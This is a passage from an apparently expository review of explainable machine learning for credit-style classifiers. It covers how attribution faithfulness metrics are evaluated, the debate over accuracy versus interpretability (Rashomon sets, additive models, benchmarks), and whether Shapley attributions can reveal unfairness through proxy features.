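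They tested the method on 13 real datasets, eight of them for classification, and nine synthetic ones. They used random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. On the real data, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. SHAP had a higher R² than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets.

SHAP did worse than partial dependence on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, though only by 0.005 on average. This fits the proof, because when features are independent SHAP can at best reproduce the partial dependence curves, and estimating them from individual attributions adds noise. When features depend on one another, partial dependence averages the model's output over unrealistic inputs, which can distort its curves.

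Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the ranking depends entirely on whether the features are independent. The proof supports this for independent features, but the real and synthetic datasets also differ in other ways. Much of SHAP's lead also comes from the scale of the curves. When the researchers stretched or shrank each curve to fit the model, the averages rose to 0.81 for partial dependence, 0.82 for SHAP and 0.76 for LIME. LIME's rise suggests that its curves had roughly the right shape but were too flat. This difference in scale should matter to a lender that tells applicants how much each feature counted, but it may not matter to one that only wants to know which values raise the score.

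### Damaging explanations on purpose

In the same study, Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures by making explanations worse in known ways. They added random noise to the curves or shuffled each curve's values so that the effects no longer matched the right feature values. They then counted how often the original scored better than the damaged version on each measure, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

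| Measure | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity (entropy) | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation, the correlation between predicted and actual falls in score, has only a small lead over the new method, which could be chance.

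Complexity and sparseness did worse than chance because noise tends to exaggerate a few features, which makes an explanation look more concentrated. They can still be useful for checking how much a reader has to take in, since they were never measures of faithfulness. But when a toolkit lists them beside faithfulness scores, people may treat a simpler explanation as a better one.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a measure is good either. Max-sensitivity did well because noisy and shuffled curves are jagged, so nearby cases get different explanations. If the researchers had instead damaged the explanations by flattening every curve, the damaged versions would have scored better on max-sensitivity, because an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score.

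Infidelity's failure is more worrying because it is supposed to measure faithfulness. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the failure to shuffling, which leaves the sizes of the effects unchanged, and they argue that infidelity mostly tests sizes. Another possible cause is that they made small random changes to the input. For small changes, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are the slopes of the score at that point, not total contributions such as Shapley values. If an applicant's income is so low that a few pounds more would make no difference, the slope for income is zero, but income's contribution to the denial may be large. Infidelity measured with small changes would penalise an attribution that reported this contribution correctly.

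### Which measures rise and fall together

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 measures on four models that process scanned documents, using 13 explanation methods and eight datasets. It calculated rank correlations between the measures.

| Measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two deletion measures, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a similar correlation measure | Strong |
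| Sensitivity-n, which compares summed attributions with changes in output, against other faithfulness measures | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Infidelity or monotonicity against other faithfulness measures | None |
| Entropy, sparseness and a count of important features | About 0.54 to 0.66 |

Saifullah and colleagues judged infidelity and monotonicity unsuitable for their setting. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output changes steadily in one direction as features are replaced in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. It was usually 0 because a little noise could break the pattern. Infidelity, which they also calculated with random noise, was nearly the same for almost every explanation method.

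These correlations look much stronger than the 0.00 to 0.34 that Tomsett and colleagues found between a faithfulness correlation and deletion of the most relevant pixels. This is probably partly because Tomsett and colleagues compared scores for individual images, while Saifullah and colleagues first averaged the scores over each dataset. Measures can agree on which method is better overall and still disagree about the explanation for one applicant.

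Agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the measures in the first row are based on how the score changes when features are removed, so the resulting unrealistic inputs could distort all of them in the same way.

### Different claims or bad measures?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many of these conflicts are not errors. They describe each measure as a combination of three choices: which inputs to compare, which model response counts as success, and how to combine the results. They express eight existing measures in this form, including the four below.

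| Measure | Comparison | Success | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The case without the named features | The score falls a lot | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The case with only the named features | The score stays high | None needed |
| Infidelity | The case after random changes | The score falls by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | The case with random sets of features replaced | The score falls most where the attributions predict the largest falls | Correlation |

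To prove that the choices matter, they construct a classifier with four features and compare three explanations of one of its outputs. The first is best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The scores are exact, so the conflict doesn't come from sampling or measurement error.

They point out that an explanation such as "missed payments" is ambiguous. It could mean that the score depended on missed payments or that missed payments were enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second. On this view, there is no single correct measure, and the choice depends on what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues work through one such use, the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants.

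This approach resolves the disagreement over debt and missed payments. Suppose the letter to the applicant will name one feature to explain what prevented them from getting a loan. The right test is whether the same applicant without that feature would get a different decision, not just a lower score. By this test, missed payments and short history are both correct answers, but debt isn't.

Debt does better on sufficiency because it raises the score more on its own. It is therefore the right feature to report to a risk manager who wants to know which single mark most affects the estimate for an otherwise clean applicant. But neither feature is enough for a denial by itself, so a letter naming debt because of its sufficiency score would mislead the applicant.

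*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* takes the opposing view and concludes, as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Monotonicity supports this view, because it nearly always returns 0 and so can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, whatever claim it tests. Shanklin and colleagues' framework could also make it too easy to excuse a measure, since almost any formula tests some claim. That defence should count only if someone can state the claim in advance and explain why a user would want to know whether it is true.

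The two views are compatible, and each seems right about different cases. In the loan example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency must conflict because they test different claims, since the table gives the exact score for every possible applicant. The change in alpha when Tomsett and colleagues switched from average to random colours is harder to classify. The two versions test different claims if the evaluator cares about a particular replacement, but if both are only ways to remove information, at least one does it badly.

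Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- **Exact answers.** On a classifier small enough to check every input, researchers can work out whether a stated claim is true and then calculate the measure in the usual way, with sampling and replacement values. A measure that gets its own claim wrong is unreliable. If two measures each get their own claim right and still conflict, they are testing different claims.
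- **More computation.** Errors from random sampling shrink as the number of samples grows, but a conflict between claims remains.
- **Targeted damage.** Researchers can alter an explanation so that the stated claim becomes false and see whether the score gets worse. For infidelity, this would mean repeating the shuffling test with slopes instead of contributions, or with changes that replace whole features. If the shuffled explanations still scored better, the mismatch between slopes and contributions could not be the reason.

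Even tests with known answers depend on what the researchers count as the true explanation. In the loan tree that checks debt first, a measure that gave debt no importance would fail a test based on the applicant's path through the tree but pass one based on the tree's decisions.

### What to report with a score

A bare statement such as "faithfulness: 0.82" is almost meaningless. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, examining why scores vary, and looking for ways to trick a measure, as the edge detector did. Together with the other findings, this suggests that a report should state:

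- the explanation method and its settings, including the baseline
- the claim being tested, and who will use the explanation for what
- which features the evaluator changed, what replaced them, and whether the resulting inputs are realistic
- whether success concerns the score or the decision
- how many cases the evaluator tested, the spread of the results, and how many explanations failed
- the results for a random explanation and a deliberately damaged one
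- whether the ranking of methods changes under another reasonable replacement value or measure

The comparison with a random explanation matters even for the simple loan classifier. Suppose half of the denied applicants have debt, and each letter names the feature with the highest Shapley value. Removing that feature always leads to approval. But removing one of the applicant's marks at random would lead to approval 83% of the time, because either mark works for applicants without debt and two of the three work for applicants with it. A lender that reported a success rate of 85% would be giving explanations barely better than random ones.

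## Does an explainable classifier have to be less accurate?

A lender that keeps an opaque classifier and explains its decisions afterwards loses no accuracy, because the explanations don't change the decisions. Any trade-off between accuracy and explainability therefore concerns intrinsically interpretable classifiers. Developers restrict these to forms that people can read, such as short rules, small trees or sums of a few terms, which may rule out the most accurate classifier.

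### What the restriction costs and what it saves

Let F be the restricted class of classifiers, and let G be a larger class that contains every member of F. The most accurate member of F also belongs to G, so the most accurate member of G must be at least as accurate, regardless of any experimental result.

But a lender never finds out which member is best. It has records of some past applicants and trains a classifier f̂ that does well on them. If R(f) is the error rate of a classifier f on everyone who might apply, the error of f̂ has three parts:

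R(f̂) = R\* + (R_F − R\*) + (R(f̂) − R_F)

R\* is the error that no classifier using these features could avoid, since some people with identical records repay and others don't. R_F is the lowest error rate in the restricted class, so the second part, the approximation error, is the error added by the restriction. The third part, the estimation error, comes from learning from a limited sample. Moving to a larger class can only reduce the approximation error, but it usually increases the estimation error, because more of the classifiers in it fit the sample by luck.

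Suppose other facts divide the applicants whom the lender's rule approves into 20 equally common kinds. In 18 of these kinds, 20% of applicants fail to repay, and in the other two, 60% do. A restricted classifier has to treat all 20 kinds alike. A classifier from the larger class can decide separately for each kind, based on what most past applicants of that kind did. The table shows the average error in percent.

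| Part of the error | Restricted class | Larger class, 3 past applicants of each kind | Larger class, 51 of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Approximation | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimation | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 24.0 | 28.3 | 22.1 |

With only three past applicants of each kind, there is about a 10% chance that two of the three in a given ordinary kind happened to default, and the classifier chosen from the larger class then denies that kind. The restricted classifier is therefore about four points more accurate with 60 past applicants and two points less accurate with about 1,000.

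### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the supposed trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple classifiers when the features are meaningful, as they are in most tables of data about people.

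She criticises a widely copied figure from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The figure has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network and blame the tree's readability for the difference in accuracy.

Her main argument is that people can improve their predictions during development by reading their models. She worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models, finding errors in the data and processing the data again improved the predictions significantly. In terms of the decomposition, better features lower the unavoidable error, which the choice of model class cannot change.

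This is a good reason to use readable models during development but a weaker reason to deploy one, because once the data are clean, the developer can train an opaque classifier on them too. The comparison is then again between the accuracy of two models on a fixed dataset.

Complexity can also reduce accuracy in use, because more inputs allow more data-entry errors, which a test on clean data would not show. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, and she reports that three rules using only age and past crimes are equally accurate. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one error.

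Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, meaning how few parts a model has, especially when the model is extremely small. They deny a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they define interpretability as whatever constraints help people understand models in a particular field. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the denial hard to test, because a developer who can choose the constraint after seeing which ones reduce accuracy will often find one that doesn't. A lender should therefore decide what its audience needs to understand before comparing models' accuracy.

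### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for why simple classifiers do so well is that most problems have many good classifiers. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same killing differently. The Rashomon set contains all the classifiers of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best one:

Rashomon set = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

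Here L is the error rate on the training data, and f̂ is the member of F with the lowest L.

The example with 20 kinds of applicant shows why noisy data make the set larger. There are about a million ways to approve some kinds and deny the others. The best one denies only the two risky kinds. Approving a risky kind adds 1 point of error, and denying an ordinary kind adds 3. If we use true error rates rather than sample error rates, and a margin of 2 points, the set has four members: the best classifier, two that deny only one risky kind, and one that approves everyone.

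Now suppose that a random 20% of the records show the wrong outcome. Each wrong record favours the worse classifier, so every gap shrinks. If the share of wrong records is ρ, each gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, which is 0.6 here. Denying an ordinary kind now adds only 1.8 points, which is within the margin, so 18 more classifiers enter the set.

All 18 are more complicated than approving everyone, since each denies both risky kinds and one ordinary kind. So a larger set doesn't necessarily contain a simpler classifier. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which it should. Suppose every complex classifier has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance is how much two classifiers differ as functions. Then each ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple classifier. If several such balls fit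 without overlapping, the set contains at least that many simple classifiers.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider this condition reasonable because shallow trees can usually approximate deeper ones closely. The condition fails when the outcome depends on a complicated combination of features that no shallow tree can approximate well.

Listing the whole Rashomon set is possible only for some kinds of model. As a quick check, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, suggest training several different kinds of model. If they perform similarly, a simple and accurate model probably exists.

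A dataset from FICO, a US credit scoring company, passes this check. It has 23 features about people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default. FICO released it for a competition to explain opaque models. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, the organisers thought no interpretable model would be accurate on it.

| Classifier | Readable | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | No | 69.7% |
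| Neural network with 8 layers | No | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | No | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | No | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | Yes | 73.8% |
| Tree with 7 leaves | Yes | About 72% |
| Sum of scores for 11 features | Yes | 72.3% |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the models' ranking means little. The important result is that they were similarly accurate even though they rely on different features. FICO's features were already meaningful summaries of people's records, and Rudin expects simple models to do well with such features.

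### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, connect noise to simplicity through the way analysts work:

1. Random errors in the outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Models that look good in training therefore do worse on new data.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on held-out data, and they switch to a simpler class.
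4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best, which makes it more likely that an even simpler one is good enough.

They tested several of these steps. On four real datasets, adding noise reduced the tree depth that did best on held-out data. On 14 datasets, the share of good trees fell as the permitted depth rose from one to seven. When they added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average. They also cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

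The argument is convincing for lending, where a borrower may default because of an illness or a lost job that no feature could have predicted. But Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The third step also depends on the amount of data. A bank with ten million past loans can average out much of the noise, so its analysts have less reason to switch to a simpler class of models than analysts at a lender with a thousand.

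### Additive models

The main readable competitors to opaque classifiers on tables are generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the readings:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For classification, the model usually converts the total to a probability. A lender can plot each curve to see, for example, how the risk changes with income. Unlike logistic regression, which allows only straight lines, a GAM can show risk falling steeply up to some income and then levelling off.

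The most widely used modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes how the EBM builds each curve from many small trees. The EBM can then add terms for pairs of features.

The loan example shows why the pairs matter. The best sum of separate effects, which Selbæk and Hammer's method rebuilt from partial dependence curves, explains 78% of the variation in the denial score. With a threshold of 0.5, this sum wrongly denies people who have debt and one other mark. Adding one term for the combination of missed payments and short history raises the explained variation to 98% and makes all eight decisions correct.

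The pair term also makes the model harder to read. One way to write the improved model starts at 0.1125 and adds 0.225 for debt, 0.075 for missed payments, 0.05 for short history and another 0.5 when missed payments and short history occur together. Another way centres every term on its average, so that missed payments add 0.325 on their own and the pair term is smaller. Both versions give identical scores, but a reader of the first would think missed payments matter little by themselves. The car insurance study warns about this ambiguity.

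Modelling interactions between pairs of features is not always enough. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that generalized additive models (GAMs) lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate, though they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

### Comparisons across many datasets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues ran the broadest direct test of GAMs, comparing seven of them with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 benchmark tables. They tuned every model extensively, using 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. They assessed interpretability themselves, by examining the models' plots.

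"No strict trade-off" means only that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. Readable models could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on some datasets. The researchers also judged the plots themselves, so we don't know whether a loan officer could use them.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, found a small loss in performance across 40 classification datasets, 24 of them real and 16 synthetic tests of interactions. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Krishnamoorthy's method, a short weighted list of patterns, came within 1.4 points of well-tuned boosted trees. An EBM did slightly better than this method, but it gave readers much larger tables of values to look up.

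Here explainability was measured by the number of fitted components a reader would have to inspect, and the new method had roughly 14 to 28 times fewer than the boosted trees. Like a count of leaves, this measure does not show whether each part makes sense to the reader.

Krishnamoorthy also identifies an avoidable source of lost accuracy. To keep a model short, many methods first discard features that predict little on their own. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, missed payments alone provide 0.31 bits of information about the lender's decision, short history alone provides another 0.31, and the two together provide 0.81. These methods would keep both features. But if the lender denied applicants with either missed payments or a short history but not both, each feature alone would provide no information and the pair would provide a full bit. The methods would then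 discard both features, and the short model would fail even though a short rule could predict every decision. Krishnamoorthy's method therefore scores pairs before discarding anything. It still does worse when three or more features matter only in combination.

The largest recent benchmark can't settle the question, because it includes no opaque models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, including seven methods on 79 two-class classification datasets. On those 79, EBMs had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic method) did badly, and the results of the other five overlapped too much to rank them. Properties of the datasets, such as their size or how much the classes overlapped, did not reliably predict which method would do best.

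Billa and colleagues argue that interpretability can't be compared objectively across different kinds of model, so they compared it only within each kind. They counted non-zero coefficients in linear models and nodes in trees. The standard tree algorithm already produced readable trees, but GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse tree, produced much smaller and more readable ones that were only slightly less accurate.

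However, their list of interpretable methods is broad enough to include nearest neighbours, which classifies an applicant by looking up the most similar past applicants. The procedure is easy to understand, but with 50 features it may not be clear why two applicants count as similar.

### Foundation models for tables

Opaque models have improved since many of these comparisons. The strongest ones for tables had been boosted trees and tuned neural networks. A newer kind, the foundation model for tables, is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the labels of the rest. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes a company's benchmark in which the newest foundation models compete with these older models and win on accuracy about 83% of the time.

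Win rates don't show how large the wins are, but average AUC figures from the consultancy AIMultiple suggest that many are small. On medium-sized datasets that mix numbers and categories, the foundation model LimiX-2 scored 85.5%, compared with 83.4% for the best older model. On one group of purely numeric datasets, LimiX-2 scored 93.7% and logistic regression scored 91.2%. Logistic regression did much worse on mixed data, at 77.5%.

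These figures come from a commercial website, so they deserve less weight than the research benchmarks. Logistic regression is also a weaker model than a GAM with flexible curves, so its gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by choosing a readable classifier. But a GAM that matched boosted trees in a 2024 study may not match the best opaque model now.

Foundation models may also help make readable models more accurate. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using them to choose which pairs of features a GAM should include. The final classifier is still a GAM that people can plot.

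Whether a small gap matters depends on the number of decisions and how serious each mistake is. One percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions for a lender with 100,000 applicants. A gap that small is also hard to detect, because with 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 72%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 1.4 points. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to more complex ones in steps, and carefully measuring the gain each time. A lender that does this will know how much accuracy it loses on its own data by using a readable model, which it could not learn from any benchmark.

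### When people judge the explainability

The benchmarks all assume that some kinds of classifier are more explainable than others. *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2023) instead measured how explainable users found five common kinds of algorithm on two datasets. The ratings did not follow the smooth curve of the usual diagrams, and the trade-off between accuracy and explainability varied with the situation, including how complex the data were. The study did not test users' understanding.

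*It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), by Andrew Bell and colleagues, also tested explainability on people, in two public policy settings. It measured whether they could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important feature, and how well they felt they understood the model. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that opaque models could be as explainable to people as interpretable ones, partly because extra information about a model may confuse its users. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing a model's coefficients sometimes made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

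Bell and colleagues therefore disagree both with defenders of opaque models, who assume that readability reduces accuracy, and with Rudin, who assumes that readable models are easier to understand. Neither assumption holds for every audience and task. The two kinds of model still aren't interchangeable. An auditor with time to read a seven-leaf tree can check every decision it could make, and a short test of whether users can anticipate outputs doesn't measure that.

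The choice of measure can even determine whether accuracy and explainability correlate positively or negatively. To calculate the correlation across algorithms, a researcher has to give each one an explainability score. If the scores reflect the usual assumption that neural networks rank low and linear models high, a negative correlation shows only that the complex models were more accurate on the chosen data. The FICO results would give a positive correlation, because the four readable classifiers in that table average 72.8% accuracy and the four opaque ones 71.7%.

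### Images and text

The case for simple classifiers is weakest for photographs, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a short list of pixels would not be a useful explanation even if it predicted well. Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on such data. But they argue that developers can build networks with readable intermediate steps, and they cite several image networks that they say do this without losing accuracy.

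One approach, the concept bottleneck model, classifies in two stages. A neural network first converts the raw input into concepts that people understand, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and a second model then predicts the species from those concepts alone. A lender could similarly use a language model to record whether each applicant's letter mentions a job loss or an illness, and then apply a short rule to the answers.

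The first stage remains opaque. If the language model wrongly records a job loss, the rule's explanation will be clear but based on a false fact. But a loan officer can check that fact by reading the letter, which is much easier than checking a score.

Accuracy can fall if the concepts leave out something that matters. Many versions therefore pass graded scores instead of yes/no answers to the second stage and use a small neural network there, which makes that stage hard to interpret too. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026, *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*) replaced that network with a decision tree that applies at most eight yes/no tests to the concepts. On a standard set of bird photographs, it matched the accuracy of a model whose second stage had 60,000 parameters.

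The tree achieved this partly by passing 43% of the photographs to an opaque classifier. The comparison was also with another concept-based model rather than the best image classifier available, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses by relying on concepts.

### Passing hard cases to an opaque classifier

Schwartz and colleagues developed such trees for classification in general. Each leaf either assigns a class or passes its cases to an opaque classifier. For the cases that the tree classifies, the path to the leaf is an exact explanation, because every case that reaches the same leaf gets the same class. The tree also determines which cases to pass on, so people can read the reason for that too.

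A leaf passes its n cases to the opaque classifier if b + λn < t. Here t is the number of mistakes the leaf would make by assigning them all their most common class, b is the number the opaque classifier makes on the same cases, and λ is the penalty the developer sets for each case left without an exact explanation.

Suppose a lender has a tree with four leaves and tests it on 1,000 applicants.

| Leaf | Applicants | Mistakes by the tree | Mistakes by the opaque classifier | Mistakes saved per applicant |
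|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 40 | 38 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 24 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 200 | 70 | 40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 100 | 15 | 14 | 0.01 |

The tree alone is 84.5% accurate, and the opaque classifier 88.4%. With λ = 0.1, only leaf 3, the one group the tree classifies badly, sends its applicants to the opaque classifier. This raises accuracy to 87.5%, and 80% of applicants still get an exact explanation. With λ = 0.02, leaf 2 sends its applicants there too, which adds only 0.6 points and lowers the share with an exact explanation to 60%.

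Schwartz and colleagues compared three ways of building such trees. The simplest grows an ordinary tree and only then chooses which leaves should pass on their cases. Across 15 real datasets, the three methods differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. The gaps reached 10.9 points on several small datasets, but no method was consistently better. A developer can therefore usually start with the simplest one.

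The approach lets a system give up some explainability for accuracy instead of choosing one or the other, but the loss falls unevenly on applicants. Those in leaf 3 get the more accurate decision without the exact reasons for it, and some groups may fall into such leaves more often than others. Their cases are also the hardest to judge, and they may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

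### Keeping the opaque classifier

*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that many practitioners don't want to give up the accuracy of opaque models and prefer to explain them afterwards. Rudin objects that such explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation matched the classifier everywhere, it could replace the classifier. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the remaining cases, and nobody knows which cases those are.

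This objection is strong against surrogates of the whole classifier. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because a counterfactual can be correct without reproducing the classifier, and the lender can check each one by running the classifier again.

The choice therefore depends on what the audience has to understand. If a lender only needs to tell applicants what would have changed their decisions, it can keep the opaque classifier and lose no accuracy. If an analyst has to know how the classifier will treat new applicants, checked counterfactuals for past applicants are not enough, and a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. Rudin adds that a developer who finds a problem in an opaque system has to troubleshoot both the classifier and the model that explains it.

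### Training time and other costs

Finding a good readable classifier can take more computing than finding a good opaque one. Standard tree algorithms choose one question at a time without revising earlier choices, which is fast but can miss the best small tree. Finding the best tree is computationally hard, and the time needed can grow very quickly with the number of features.

Billa and colleagues found in their benchmark that GOSDT took about 100 times as long as the standard tree algorithm, and that a GAM built from neural networks took even longer. They call this extra time an "interpretability tax", although they compared interpretable methods only with one another and ran everything on a single processor core.

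The extra computing time is often acceptable. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues needed 8.1 seconds to find their seven-leaf tree for the FICO data and 3.15 seconds for the sum of 11 scores. Listing a whole Rashomon set takes minutes for most problems of reasonable size. These times would hardly matter for a lender that retrains its model once a month, but they might for a fraud detection system that retrains every few minutes.

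Explaining an opaque classifier's decisions also takes computation. A lender that uses Shapley values has to calculate or estimate them for every applicant who gets an explanation, whereas reading a path through a small tree takes almost no computation. With enough applicants, the computation saved on explanations can exceed the extra computation needed to train the tree.

When building an interpretable model, people's time may be a larger expense than computing. Rudin, Chen and colleagues say that interpretable models can be much harder to create, because developers may have to work with experts in the field and revise their idea of what counts as interpretable several times. Interpretable models also reveal problems in the data. Fixing these delays deployment but produces a better model.

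## Can explanations show whether a classifier is unfair?

Writers on responsible AI often present explainability as a way to make classifiers fair. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also discuss fairness. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists fairness among the benefits of explanations, saying they can uncover bias in a model's predictions.

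The simplest argument for judging fairness from explanations is that if an attribution gives no weight to a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, the classifier must be treating ethnic groups fairly. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) quotes one article that calls an algorithm fair if it makes no explicit use of protected features. It cites another that takes a low attribution for such features as a guarantee of demographic parity.

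But a classifier can ignore ethnicity and still approve two groups at very different rates. A classifier that uses ethnicity can also spread its errors more evenly across groups than one that doesn't.

### A zero attribution and a gap in approvals

Suppose the lender records each applicant's ethnicity, but its classifier still denies exactly those applicants who have both missed payments and a short credit history. The applicants belong to two ethnic groups of equal size. Short histories are more common in the second group because more of its members immigrated recently. Within each group, missed payments and short histories occur independently.

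| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40% | 50% |
| Short credit history | 20% | 60% |
| Both, so denied | 8% | 30% |
| Approved | 92% | 70% |

Changing an applicant's ethnicity never changes the decision. Every applicant's Shapley value for ethnicity, calculated against a fixed baseline, is therefore zero, and no minimal counterfactual includes ethnicity. Yet the approval rates differ by 22 percentage points. Short credit history is a proxy feature here, meaning it carries information about a protected characteristic. Deleting ethnicity from the records would not change any decision.

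Shapley values based on conditional averages would give ethnicity some weight, because it is correlated with credit history, so they can't show whether the lender is discriminating directly.

The 22-point gap means the classifier fails demographic parity. Whether it also fails equalized odds depends on how many of the people it denies would have repaid, and no attribution contains that information.

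### When using the characteristic makes errors more equal

The same fact can mean different things in different groups. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests. Some students can afford training and repeated attempts and others can't, so the same score may predict different results at college.

Suppose another lender decides only by the length of an applicant's credit history. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay.

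| Credit history | First group: would repay | Second group: would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 54 of 60 | 24 of 24 |
| Medium | 4 of 20 | 30 of 36 |
| Short | 2 of 20 | 6 of 40 |

Most of this lender's past applicants came from the first group, so its classifier learned to approve only people with long histories. In the second group, many reliable payers have medium histories because they arrived in the country a few years ago. A classifier that uses ethnicity could approve people with medium histories in the second group only.

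| | Ignoring ethnicity: first group, second group | Using ethnicity: first group, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 90%, 40% | 90%, 90% |
| Bad payers approved | 15%, 0% | 15%, 15% |
| Accuracy | 88%, 64% | 88%, 88% |

Using ethnicity closes both gaps in error rates and raises accuracy. An auditor who checked that ethnicity had zero attribution would pass the classifier that rejects 60% of the good payers in the second group and fail the one that meets equalized odds exactly. The law might still forbid the lender to use ethnicity.

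### Dividing a measured gap among the features

Ordinary attributions explain a score, so they were never designed to explain a difference between groups. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, apply Shapley values to the difference itself. For demographic parity, their method amounts to these steps:

1. Choose a set S of features. Each person keeps their own values for the features in S and takes the remaining values from someone picked at random from the whole population.
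2. Run the classifier on these mixed cases and average its output separately for each group. The difference between the two averages is v(S).
3. Repeat this for every set of features.
4. Give each feature a weighted average of how much v changes when the feature joins a set, using the usual Shapley weights.

In symbols, with f for the classifier's output:

v(S) = average of f(own values for S, random values for the rest) in the first group − the same average in the second group

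When S is empty, both groups have the same random values, so v is zero. When S contains every feature, v is the actual gap. The shares therefore add up to the gap. For equalized odds, the averages include only people with the same actual outcome.

In the example with approval rates of 92% and 70%, let f be 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. Across both groups, 45% of people have missed payments and 40% have a short history. If people keep their own payment records but get random credit histories, the denial rates are 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% and 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%, a gap of 4 points. If they keep their own histories but get random payment records, the rates are 0.45 × 0.20 = 9% and 0.45 × 0.60 = 27%, a gap of 18 points. If they keep both, the gap is the full 22 points. Missed payments therefore account for 4 points, short history for 18 and ethnicity for none, regardless of which feature is added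 first.

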